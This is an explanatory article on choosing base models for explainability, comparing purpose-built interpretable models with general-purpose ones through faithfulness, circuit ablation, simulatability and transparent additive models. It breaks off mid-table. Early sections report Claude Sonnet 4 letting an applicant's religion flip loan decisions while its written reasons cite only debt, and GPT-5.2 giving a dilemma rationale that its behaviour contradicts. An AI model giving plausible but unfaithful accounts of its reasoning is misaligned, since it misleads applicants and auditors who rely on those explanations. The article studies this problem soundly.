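# Choosing a Base Model for Explainability: Purpose-Built and General-Purpose Language Models Compared

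## What does it mean to choose a model for its explanations?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. Banks, hospitals and public offices build systems on such models, and the base model is the one a system runs on. (Many researchers use the term only for a pretrained model not yet tuned to follow instructions.) Buyers usually compare base models on ability, speed and price. If the system will help decide about someone's credit or medical care, they may also want to know why it produced a given output. They can choose either a general-purpose or a purpose-built model. Developers train a general-purpose model for capability alone, so explanations have to come from separate tools afterwards. The designers of a purpose-built model accept limits on its architecture or training objective so that people can explain its predictions. For example, they may force every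 prediction through a layer of named concepts or remove most of the network's connections.

### One loan decision, three explanations

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, act as a loan officer. They wrote synthetic applications and varied one attribute at a time. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one version and approved the other, and based its written reasoning on the same debt-to-income ratio both times. It described the ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. It did not cite religion as a factor in either explanation.

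One flipped pair is weak evidence, since a model's answer can vary from run to run and the researchers took a single response per version. The pattern over 2,500 applications is stronger evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often ($p = 9.15 \times 10^{-7}$), but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The other six models in the study cited religion too often on this task for the researchers to count it as a hidden influence.

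Suppose a bank rejects an application and the applicant asks why. The bank could return the application with the influential words highlighted. The highlighting is based on attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The simplest way to get one is to delete a phrase and see whether the output changes. In this case, the sentence about religion would be highlighted. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such scores show which inputs matter, not how the model uses them. Different scoring methods can also give quite different results for the same prediction.

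A second kind of explanation lists the concepts active inside the model, such as high debt, steady income or religious affiliation, and how much each contributed to the decision. Nobody produced such a list for this case, and an outside user could not, because doing so requires access to the model's internals.

The third is the written reason, the one the experiment recorded. It is easy to read, but it leaves out the sentence that flipped the decision. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes plausibility, whether an explanation convinces a reader, from faithfulness, whether it matches what caused the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and such explanations do damage in finance, medicine or law.

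The start-up Guide Labs, which develops purpose-built models, starts from a slightly different trio. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) want a user to be able to find out which parts of the input mattered, which topics or ideas inside the model were responsible, and which training data the output resembles. They deliberately leave out written reasons because, in their view, nothing in ordinary training ties the text a model writes about itself to the computation behind its answer.

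### The parts of a network

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that list step by step. The list at any point along the way is the hidden state, a vector $h$ with $d$ entries. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to the hidden state and does not overwrite it. Leaving out some rescaling, the state after $L$ layers is therefore a sum:

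$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

The attention parts carry information from one token's position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) parts consist of neurons, which transform the information at each position. A neuron multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The output is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights, and a large model has billions of them.

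In its last step, the model gives every token $y$ in its vocabulary a score, called the logit, by taking the dot product of the final hidden state $h$ and a stored vector $W_y$ for that token: $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit for "approve" is 2 higher than the logit for "reject", "approve" is about 7.4 times as likely ($e^2$). A concept-based explanation tries to divide that difference of 2 among concepts. In an invented example, steady income might contribute +3, debt −1.5 and religious affiliation +0.5.

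Training lowers a single number, the loss. For a model that predicts the next token it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x^i \mid x^{<i}),$$

the average penalty for giving the true token $x^i$ a low probability, given the tokens before it. A probability of 0.5 for the right token costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11. Researchers often use this loss as a measure of capability. No term in it rewards a model for having readable parts.

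A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers think produces a particular behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They test this by ablation, which means setting some components to zero or freezing them at their average activation, and then checking how the logits change. If "are" still has a higher logit than "is" when everything outside the circuit is frozen, the circuit is sufficient for that behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses average activations for its main results because setting components to zero, though simpler, can push a network into states that never occur in normal use.

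Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. A feature here is a pattern in the hidden state, often a direction, that corresponds to a concept. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but when $d$ is in the thousands, it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could use these directions for its features, with a little interference between them, and each neuron would then take part in many features.

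Superposition is still only a hypothesis about why neurons are hard to read. As evidence for it, Barez and colleagues cite sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. These have recovered millions of features, many of them easier to interpret than single neurons. But sparse autoencoders can also find readable features where there is no superposition, and Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that neurons can come to mix concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. This matters when choosing a model because several purpose-built designs are meant to prevent superposition. If neurons are hard to read for some other reason, those designs may address the wrong problem.

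### Read off the model, or worked out afterwards

A post-hoc explanation comes from a tool applied to a finished model. A model is inherently interpretable if people can read the explanation from the parts that produce the output. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the ACL conference on computational linguistics, distinguishes the two by whether the readable part lies on the critical computation path, so that changing it directly changes the output.

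The loan case shows how the test works. Editing a table of word scores doesn't change the decision, but setting "religious affiliation" to zero in a model that predicts through named concepts changes the logits, and perhaps the decision. A probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in the hidden state, is also post-hoc, because it could detect religion with perfect accuracy in a model that doesn't use religion.

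Some concept-based models have a side channel, an unlabelled route past the named concepts that preserves performance. The survey counts these as intrinsic designs that give up some of the match between explanation and computation. Reasoning text that a model writes before answering is on the computation path, because the model takes it as input when it produces the answer. But as Arcuschin and colleagues note, the text doesn't necessarily contain everything the model used. Every neuron in an ordinary network is also on the path. General-purpose models usually fail the test's other requirement, that the part be readable, which is much harder to check than whether it is on the path.

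A model can pass this test without being fully transparent. Madsen and colleagues describe inherent interpretability as a guarantee for particular questions about an output, and they don't claim that a person could understand their whole model.

The survey sorts purpose-built designs under five principles: functional transparency (computations in a readable mathematical form), concept alignment (internal variables that match human concepts), representational decomposability (separate regions of the hidden state for separate factors), explicit modularization (distinct modules with a router that picks among them), and latent sparsity induction (training that leaves few connections or neurons active). Each principle limits expressive power, requires labelled data or makes training harder.

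Barez and colleagues draw a coarser distinction between designs that fix the concepts in advance and designs that restrict only the structure, leaving people to find out what the model has learned. In the loan example, if the bank never thought to put religion on its list of concepts, a design with fixed concepts would have no entry for it. They suggest that structural designs may work better for failures nobody has foreseen.

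### The model to be explained and the model that explains

A base model can be the subject model, whose behaviour needs explaining, or the explainer, which produces the explanation. In the lending experiment above, Claude Sonnet 4 was the subject. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the explainers, and the subjects were separate credit-risk models.

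A more capable model may not be better at explaining another model's internals. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. A judge model compared the descriptions with reference labels. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 and close variants scored 77, while the larger and more capable Llama-3.1-70B scored 64. Part of the gap arose because the two models' hidden states differ in size, so the larger model needed an adapter. When the researchers trained the adapter beforehand, the larger model scored 74. On whole hidden states, which none of the explainers had been trained on, the copy kept a clear lead, scoring 50 to the larger model's 34 on a different measure.

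*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of themselves helped others predict their behaviour better than explanations from other model families did, even when those other models were stronger. The wider evidence is mixed. Barez and colleagues conclude that models can have special access to their own workings on some tasks, but not universally or reliably.

The model being explained and the model that writes the explanations can be chosen separately. A hospital could run a purpose-built subject model and have a general-purpose model turn the subject model's concept scores into sentences for patients. It could also use one general-purpose model for both roles.

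### What "better" has to specify

Whether purpose-built models give better explanations has no answer until someone fills in four blanks.

- Better by which measure? An explanation may be faithful to the computation, or help people predict the model's next decision (simulatability), or simply satisfy the reader, and these can come apart.
- Better for whom? The rejected applicant wants to know what to change, an auditor wants to know whether religion played a part in thousands of decisions, and an engineer wants to know which component to repair.
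- At what cost in capability? A perfectly explained loan officer that misjudges risk is no bargain.
- Better than which tools, applied to which ordinary model? A purpose-built model will look good beside a badly chosen tool.

How simple a model looks depends partly on the method used to explain it. When Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, they first measured the MLPs at their outputs, as earlier work had done, and then at the neurons' activations one step before. That change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A purpose-built model that looked 100 times simpler than a general-purpose one under the first method might show no advantage under the second.

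There are two competing expectations about how purpose-built and general-purpose models will compare. Madsen and colleagues make the fullest case for building explanations into the model. They argue that nothing in standard training pushes a network to develop readable units, so post-hoc tools search for structure that may not exist. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features in the same model. Even a faithful tool can give contradictory explanations for the same input when applied to two equally accurate models, because the models can work differently inside. Madsen and colleagues propose making the explanation part of what the model learns, and say this lowers performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models get larger.

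Those who expect more from general-purpose models point first to the inefficiency of purpose-built ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained purpose-built models with very few connections, and they call such models extremely inefficient to train and run and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. OpenAI's summary, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), presents them as a complement to post-hoc analysis. On this view, if the best models will be general-purpose anyway, somebody has to explain them, and a good tool can be applied to a model that already exists.

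The choice depends on a factual disagreement about whether ordinary training leaves readable structure in a model even when it isn't designed to produce it. Arora and colleagues found some in unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, where about 200 neurons accounted almost completely for the choice between singular and plural verbs. However, the test sentences came from four simple templates, with 40 held-out pairs for each, and subject-verb agreement is much simpler than judging a loan application.

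## What makes one explanation better than another?

Researchers judge explanations by several properties, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. Coverage and usefulness matter for comparing purpose-built and general-purpose models, as do plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability. Coverage is how much of the output the explanation accounts for. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps people do a particular job better, such as catching the model's mistakes.

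### A plausible explanation that is unfaithful

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a dilemma in which a vehicle will kill four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. Many readers would accept that reason. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve into the men. A rule against active measures would have kept the vehicle going straight both times. The researchers took only one answer per question, so chance could account for a single reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

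Reading the first explanation more carefully would not have revealed the problem, and neither would the usual measures of plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes two such measures, which are comparing the words a model highlights with the words people marked as important, and asking people directly. Both compare the explanation with human expectations, not with the model's computation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

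In their survey of intrinsic designs, Gao and colleagues warn that even explanations built into a model can look plausible without representing its reasoning, so they still need to be verified.

### Testing faithfulness by switching parts off

If the explanation is a circuit, ablation tests it directly. Arora and colleagues start from a score $m$, the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. They measure $m$ in the whole model $M$, with only the circuit $C$ working, with only the rest of the network $\bar{C}$ working, and with every component frozen at its average ($\varnothing$). Averaging each score over the test sentences, they compute

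$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better, because it means that the rest of the network can't perform the task without the circuit.

Suppose the whole model favours the right verb by 4.0 and the fully frozen model by 0.5. The circuit alone gives 3.3, and the rest of the network alone gives 1.2. Faithfulness is $(3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 0.8$, and completeness is $(1.2 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 0.2$. The circuit reproduces 80% of the preference for the right verb, but the rest of the network can still produce 20% of it.

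The two scores don't have to add up to 1. Suppose a network computes the verb in two separate places, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one of them would have both faithfulness and completeness near 1. An engineer who repaired only that circuit would find the behaviour unchanged.

The scores also depend on how a component is "switched off." *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that setting a component to zero is arbitrary and lists alternatives: its average value, its value on a different input, or the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that this choice can change faithfulness scores substantially.

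Some researchers use "faithfulness" for a different quantity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines it as the divergence between the whole model's output probabilities and the circuit's, so the ideal score is 0. A score of 0.1 would be close to perfect on that scale but very poor on Arora and colleagues' scale. The paper also compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, a check that other studies could use. Every circuit ranks at the top.

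Ablation works on both kinds of model. Arora and colleagues applied it to ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to their purpose-built models with few connections. The OpenAI team says its circuits are by no means maximally faithful. In early experiments, it found it much harder to pass even part of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with ones from other texts rather than with the single average used in mean ablation.

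### Guide Labs' five conditions

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs define inherent interpretability by five conditions. Their definition applies to attributions of any kind, whether to words or to concepts, which is useful because most explanations aren't circuits.

- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation lie on the computation path, so a separate probe fails.
- Agreement: the attribution predicts the effect of an edit before anyone makes it. If $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the predicted change in a logit and $\Delta\ell_y$ is the observed change, then $|\Delta\ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$ for some stated tolerance $\xi$. If religious affiliation contributes +0.5 to a loan approval, setting it to zero should lower the logit by about 0.5.
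- Validity: training prepared the model for the edited state. A model that has often seen hidden words can respond sensibly when someone hides one. In other models, the reaction may reflect the strangeness of the gap more than the importance of the word.
- Interpretation: the description that people read accurately states what the variable encodes.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

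Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity under "causal faithfulness", because they concern what the variables do. They group interpretation and coverage under "semantic faithfulness", which concerns whether the human description fits the variables and whether the variables explain enough of the output to be worth reading. A model can have causal faithfulness without semantic faithfulness. In the Guide Labs example, a variable named "sports" also carries information about gender. Changing it alters the output exactly as the attribution predicts, but the name is misleading because it omits gender. An auditor looking for discrimination would care more about this problem, called leakage, than about any error in the arithmetic.

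The definition comes from Guide Labs, a developer of purpose-built models, and it suits the company's product. It is based on what a training procedure guarantees, and ordinary training was never meant to guarantee any of these conditions. The validity condition also favours models that train on masked text, as Guide Labs' Steerling-8B does. Still, outsiders can check most of the conditions on any model, and ordinary models meet some of them. Their neurons are native, and those in the last layer add directly to the final hidden state, so apart from a rescaling step, each one's direct contribution to a logit is also exact. Guide Labs gets exact agreement for its concepts in much the same way, by making the logit a sum. But ordinary neurons lack trustworthy names. Because of this, a purpose-built model has to show its advantage on the semantic conditions, which can't be established by arithmetic.

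### Scores that need a concept module

Guide Labs evaluates its design with four metrics. They rely on a module that splits the final hidden state into three parts: known concepts, which have human-readable labels, unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels, and a residual. Each part raises or lowers the logits. If $a$, $b$ and $r$ are the sizes of the known, unknown and residual contributions to a logit, ignoring their signs, then concept contribution, the measure of coverage, is

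$$\frac{a + b}{a + b + r}.$$

A high score doesn't mean that named concepts explain the output, because unknown concepts also count towards the score. For example, if named concepts contribute 1.0 to a logit, unknown concepts 2.5 and the residual 0.5, the score is 87.5%, but named concepts supply only 25% of the total.

Concept loss measures whether the module detects the right concepts in a passage. The module gives concept $c$ a probability $k_{c,t}$ at each token $t$, and the metric combines these into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

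$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t}(1 - k_{c,t})$$

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each give a passage probability of 0.75. The penalty is $-\log k_c^{\text{chunk}}$ if the passage is labeled as containing the concept and $-\log(1 - k_c^{\text{chunk}})$ if it is not, so a probability of 0.75 gives a penalty of 0.29 in the first case and 1.39 in the second. The concept loss is the average penalty over all known concepts and passages. The labels come from an automatic annotator, so the metric measures agreement with that annotator.

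The independence loss checks whether the known and unknown parts carry overlapping information. If $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ contain the two parts for $N$ tokens, with their averages subtracted, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{d^2(N-1)}\lVert \Psi^\top \Phi \rVert_F^2,$$

which adds up the squared covariances between every entry of one part and every entry of the other. It is zero when the parts have no linear relationship, but it can't detect a nonlinear one. The last metric, known concept alignment, takes the tokens that a concept's vector promotes most strongly. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how well they match the concept's name and description.

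Madsen and colleagues introduce these metrics to test their claim that a model with built-in interpretability is more interpretable than one without it. But an ordinary model has no concept module, so researchers can't score it on any of the four. The metrics can show whether the design works as intended and whether it improves with size, but not whether it has an advantage over an ordinary model, or even over a purpose-built model of another type, such as one with few connections. Researchers could calculate something similar for a sparse autoencoder attached to an ordinary model, but that would test the autoencoder as much as the model.

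Simpler structural measures have a related weakness. The active connections in a network are easy to count, but the survey by Gao and colleagues concludes that proxies such as sparsity don't reliably reflect how well people understand a model.

### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability tests avoid this problem because they never look inside the model. A reader sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a related question, once without the explanation and once with it. The simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides it by the room for improvement:

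$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points and the normalized gain (NSG) is 0.3, because the explanation removed 30% of the errors.

The score does not measure whether the model behaves well. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". That is a poor policy, but a user who knows about it can predict every refusal.

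The reader can be a person or another model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested the written explanations of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as readers. The cases in each pair were real records that differed in at most two attributes, except in the ethics data. Normalized gains ranged from 11% to 37%. For roughly 5% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong answer.

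The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These replacements produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. A model with no access to the original model's workings could therefore provide about nine-tenths of the benefit, so a gain of 30% is weak evidence of faithfulness on its own. The much smaller difference between the two gains, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, is better evidence.

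Human readers benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. For example, a participant might read the model's answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and then predict its answer about a sports car. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. An explanation that makes people much more confident but barely more accurate could do harm in a bank or a hospital.

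Model readers in the same study improved far more, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the model reader's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The human sample was small, but these results give little reason to treat a model reader as a substitute for a person.

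One difficulty is that readers can answer from their own knowledge instead of from the explanation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises this as a general weakness of simulatability tests with people. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found strong signs of it in model readers. They tested predictions about text classifiers, using sets of examples in which the classifier was wrong half the time. A reader who always gave the correct label would score 50%. But on several datasets, model readers scored above 70% after seeing only the task description and class names, without any explanation or examples of the classifier's behaviour, so they must have shared many of its mistakes.

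Explanations then made little difference, even when their quality varied widely. For the class "dentist", one method gave a concept of words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor", which counted against the class. Another gave "Dentistry" and "teeth". Readers scored 71.2% on that group of classes with either method.

One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that the reader has to learn from the explanations. But when Poché and colleagues tested an empty explanation that gave only the name of the predicted class, it beat every real concept method because it revealed which class "Class 0" was. They recommend including this explanation as a baseline and using more examples that the classifier gets wrong. A concept bottleneck with concepts close to its output classes could gain the same unfair advantage.

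Researchers can also use simulatability to compare different forms of explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turned attribution scores into text and gave it to a model reader. Quoting the most influential sentence in a fixed template helped the most, while having a model rewrite the evidence as fluent prose produced only very small gains. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead trained the reader, a model with the same architecture as the subject model, to imitate the subject model's predictions from explanations, and compared it with a baseline version.

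### Passing explanations from one model to another

A related test is whether an explanation leads other readers to the same conclusion. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) applies this test to five models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models answered questions under four conditions: with no reasoning text, with their own reasoning, with another model's reasoning, and with a text that several models had composed together sentence by sentence. A separate model removed any stated answers from the reasoning so that the models couldn't copy them. The main measure, consistency, is how often the models' answers agree.

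In MedCalc-Bench, a model must work out a clinical value from a patient's notes. On 100 of its questions, shared reasoning raised consistency from 25% to as much as 66%. In the second test, Instruction Induction, a model must work out the instruction behind five input-output pairs. Consistency on this test, measured by similarity of meaning, rose from 54% to 62%.

Consistency includes agreement on wrong answers. On the medical questions, average accuracy was 29% with no reasoning, 32% with a model's own reasoning and 23% to 39% with another model's. GPT-OSS-20B scored 43% with its own reasoning but 24% with text from the smallest model. In a separate experiment, extra training for one small model raised the consistency its explanations produced from 0.11 to 0.39, but the accuracy of the models reading them stayed at about 0.30.

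Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare also rated reasoning texts from four of the set-ups, and tended to prefer those that produced more consistency. Four set-ups are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits with the test, which measures how strongly a text steers its readers. The test does not measure whether the text reflects how the original model reached its answer, so Pal and colleagues' results bear more on plausibility than on faithfulness.

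### Helping people do a task

An explanation that makes a model predictable may still not help people use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. Some participants saw how much the model added for each bathroom or square foot, and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features or eight. All participants saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the model was presented.

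People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, even though following them would have improved their estimates. They were also no better at catching mistakes. The model greatly overestimated the price of a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and participants who could see its workings corrected the price less than those who couldn't.

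The likely reason is information overload. When the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual, the difference almost disappeared. The participants were members of the public using a linear regression, so the size of the effect may not carry over to loan officers using a language model. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues isolated the effect of transparency on people's decisions, and found that making the model easier to simulate did not make it more useful.

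### Which measures apply to both kinds of model

Most of these measures can be computed on both kinds of model, though the result may depend on the tool that supplies the explanation.

| Measure | General-purpose model | Purpose-built model | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility ratings | Yes | Yes | Ignores the model's computation |
| Circuit faithfulness and completeness | Yes | Yes | Depends on the ablation method |
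| Nativeness and agreement | Yes, for neurons or input words | Yes | Can hold for variables with misleading names |
| Validity | Only for edits that training prepared it for | Only for edits that training prepared it for | Favours models trained on masked text |
| Accuracy of concept names | Yes, if a tool supplies names | Yes, if it has named parts | Also tests the tool |
| Simulatability gain | Yes | Yes | Readers may rely on their own knowledge |
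| Consistency between models | Yes, if it writes reasoning | Yes, if it writes reasoning | Counts shared errors |
| Usefulness for a task | Yes | Yes | Differences in accuracy can hide the effect |
| Guide Labs' four metrics | No | Only with a concept module | Can't show an advantage over an ordinary model |

Simulatability and usefulness allow the most direct comparison between the two kinds of model, because measuring them requires only a model's outputs and explanations. But Hong and Roth, Pal and colleagues, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested only general-purpose language models, so there are no matching scores for purpose-built ones.

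## When can a small transparent model replace the language model?

If a bank wants explanations and only needs to approve or reject applications, a model small enough to print on one page may work as well as a language model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for using such models.

### Why Rudin rejects explanations of black boxes

A black box, in Rudin's sense, is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against explaining such models afterwards:

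1. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model that imitates most of the first one's behaviour.
2. If the second model always agreed with the black box, the bank could use it instead and throw the black box away.
3. If it agrees only 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. Without knowing which ones are wrong, people can't trust the explanations, and so they can't trust the black box either.
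4. For high-stakes decisions, the bank should therefore use a model that people can understand directly, and such a model is usually accurate enough.

Two models can also produce the same outputs for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

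### Can a partly wrong explanation still help?

The choice between steps 2 and 3 applies only to explanations that imitate the whole model. Suppose deleting the sentence about religion reliably flips a loan decision. This is true of the model, but it can't replace the model because we can't use it to predict the decision on the next application. A circuit isn't an imitation either, since it is made of parts of the model.

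Rudin objects that narrower explanations can leave out too much. Her example uses heat maps that show which parts of a dog photo an image classifier relied on for each label. The map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so the maps don't explain why the classifier chose one label over the other.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, dispute the third step. They cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions in X-rays. Highlighting the parts of the image that influenced the AI made these human-AI teams 4.7 percentage points more accurate, because the radiologists became better at telling when to overrule the AI. But Hatherley and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which explanations made human-AI teams perform worse.

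These results are averages, which suit a hospital that wants to miss fewer lesions. But a rejected loan applicant needs the explanation of one particular decision to be right. Even if the method is right nine times out of ten, she can't tell whether her explanation is one of the wrong ones, so Rudin's third step holds for her unless the method can flag its likely errors.

Another defence of partial explanations is that useful scientific models often contain deliberate falsehoods. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules don't attract each other, yet it works well for many gases at ordinary pressures. *SIDEs* (2024) concludes that falsehood alone doesn't make an explanation bad, and proposes a way to separate useful simplifications from deceptive ones. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that users must know where an explanation departs from the model it explains. Users of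 post-hoc explanations often lack this knowledge, whereas physicists know roughly when the gas law fails.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* also points out that transparent models are themselves simplifications of the world. A post-hoc explanation approximates a model that already approximates the world, so errors can enter twice. A transparent model removes the gap between explanation and model, but the gap between model and world remains. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect explanation of an accurate model describes only the model. For example, a transparent model may use past crimes to predict future ones, although the past crimes don't cause the future ones. The remaining gap is therefore the important one for scientists studying the causes of crime. The loan applicant is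 asking about the bank's model, so the errors that matter to her are those between explanation and model, which a transparent model removes.

### Why a simple model may be accurate enough

The fourth step would fail if simple models were usually much less accurate. Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Her main theoretical reason is the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains that he took the name from a Japanese film in which four accounts of the same murder all seem reasonable.

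The Rashomon set contains all the models in some class $\mathcal{F}$ whose error $L$ is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best model's error:

$$R(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

If the best model $f^*$ misclassifies 20% of borrowers and the margin is one percentage point, every model with an error of 21% or less belongs to the set. A larger set is more likely to include a simple model.

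*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) suggests why these sets are often large. Noise means that the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, one of two borrowers with identical records may lose his job and default while the other repays. Noise makes complex models do worse on new data, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler ones. Among those, a larger share perform about as well as the best. The researchers proved parts of this argument for particular cases, including decision trees.

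Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says that for the trade-off to disappear, the data must be noisy enough and the simple models must be able to approximate the complex ones well. In an early example she recalls, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac, found that a simple scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, though Breiman thought this was an exception.

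The Rashomon effect complicates explanations because models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about individual applicants and rely on different variables. A transparent model shows a rejected applicant the true reason for its decision, but the bank might have chosen an equally accurate model that approved her.

### Additive models on tables

A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own score and adds up the scores. With three features, the probability $p$ that a borrower will repay comes from

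$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_3(x_3).$$

Each $f$ is a curve learned from data, so a feature's score can rise, fall or level off as the feature increases. In a linear model, each $f$ would be a straight line.

In an invented example, the constant $\beta_0$ is 0.4. The applicant's debt-to-income ratio of 45% scores −1.2, her six years in the same job score +0.9, and one missed payment scores −0.6. The total is −0.5, which gives a 38% probability of repayment. If a debt-to-income ratio of 30% scores +0.1, lowering her ratio to 30% would raise the total to 0.8 and the probability to 69%. This explanation is complete because it includes the constant and every score used in the calculation.

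A plain GAM can't represent interactions, such as debt mattering less for people with secure jobs. Some versions therefore add functions of two features, $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$, which people can plot as contour maps. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) warns that these maps can be too irregular to interpret and proposes restricting each one to a single hill or valley.

Koike also compared the Explainable Boosting Machine, a widely used additive model, with two opaque models: a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For the first three datasets below, the score is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better. For the other three, it is the typical error size, so lower is better.

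| Dataset | Plain additive | Additive with pairs | Better opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survival | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| Adult (census income) | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
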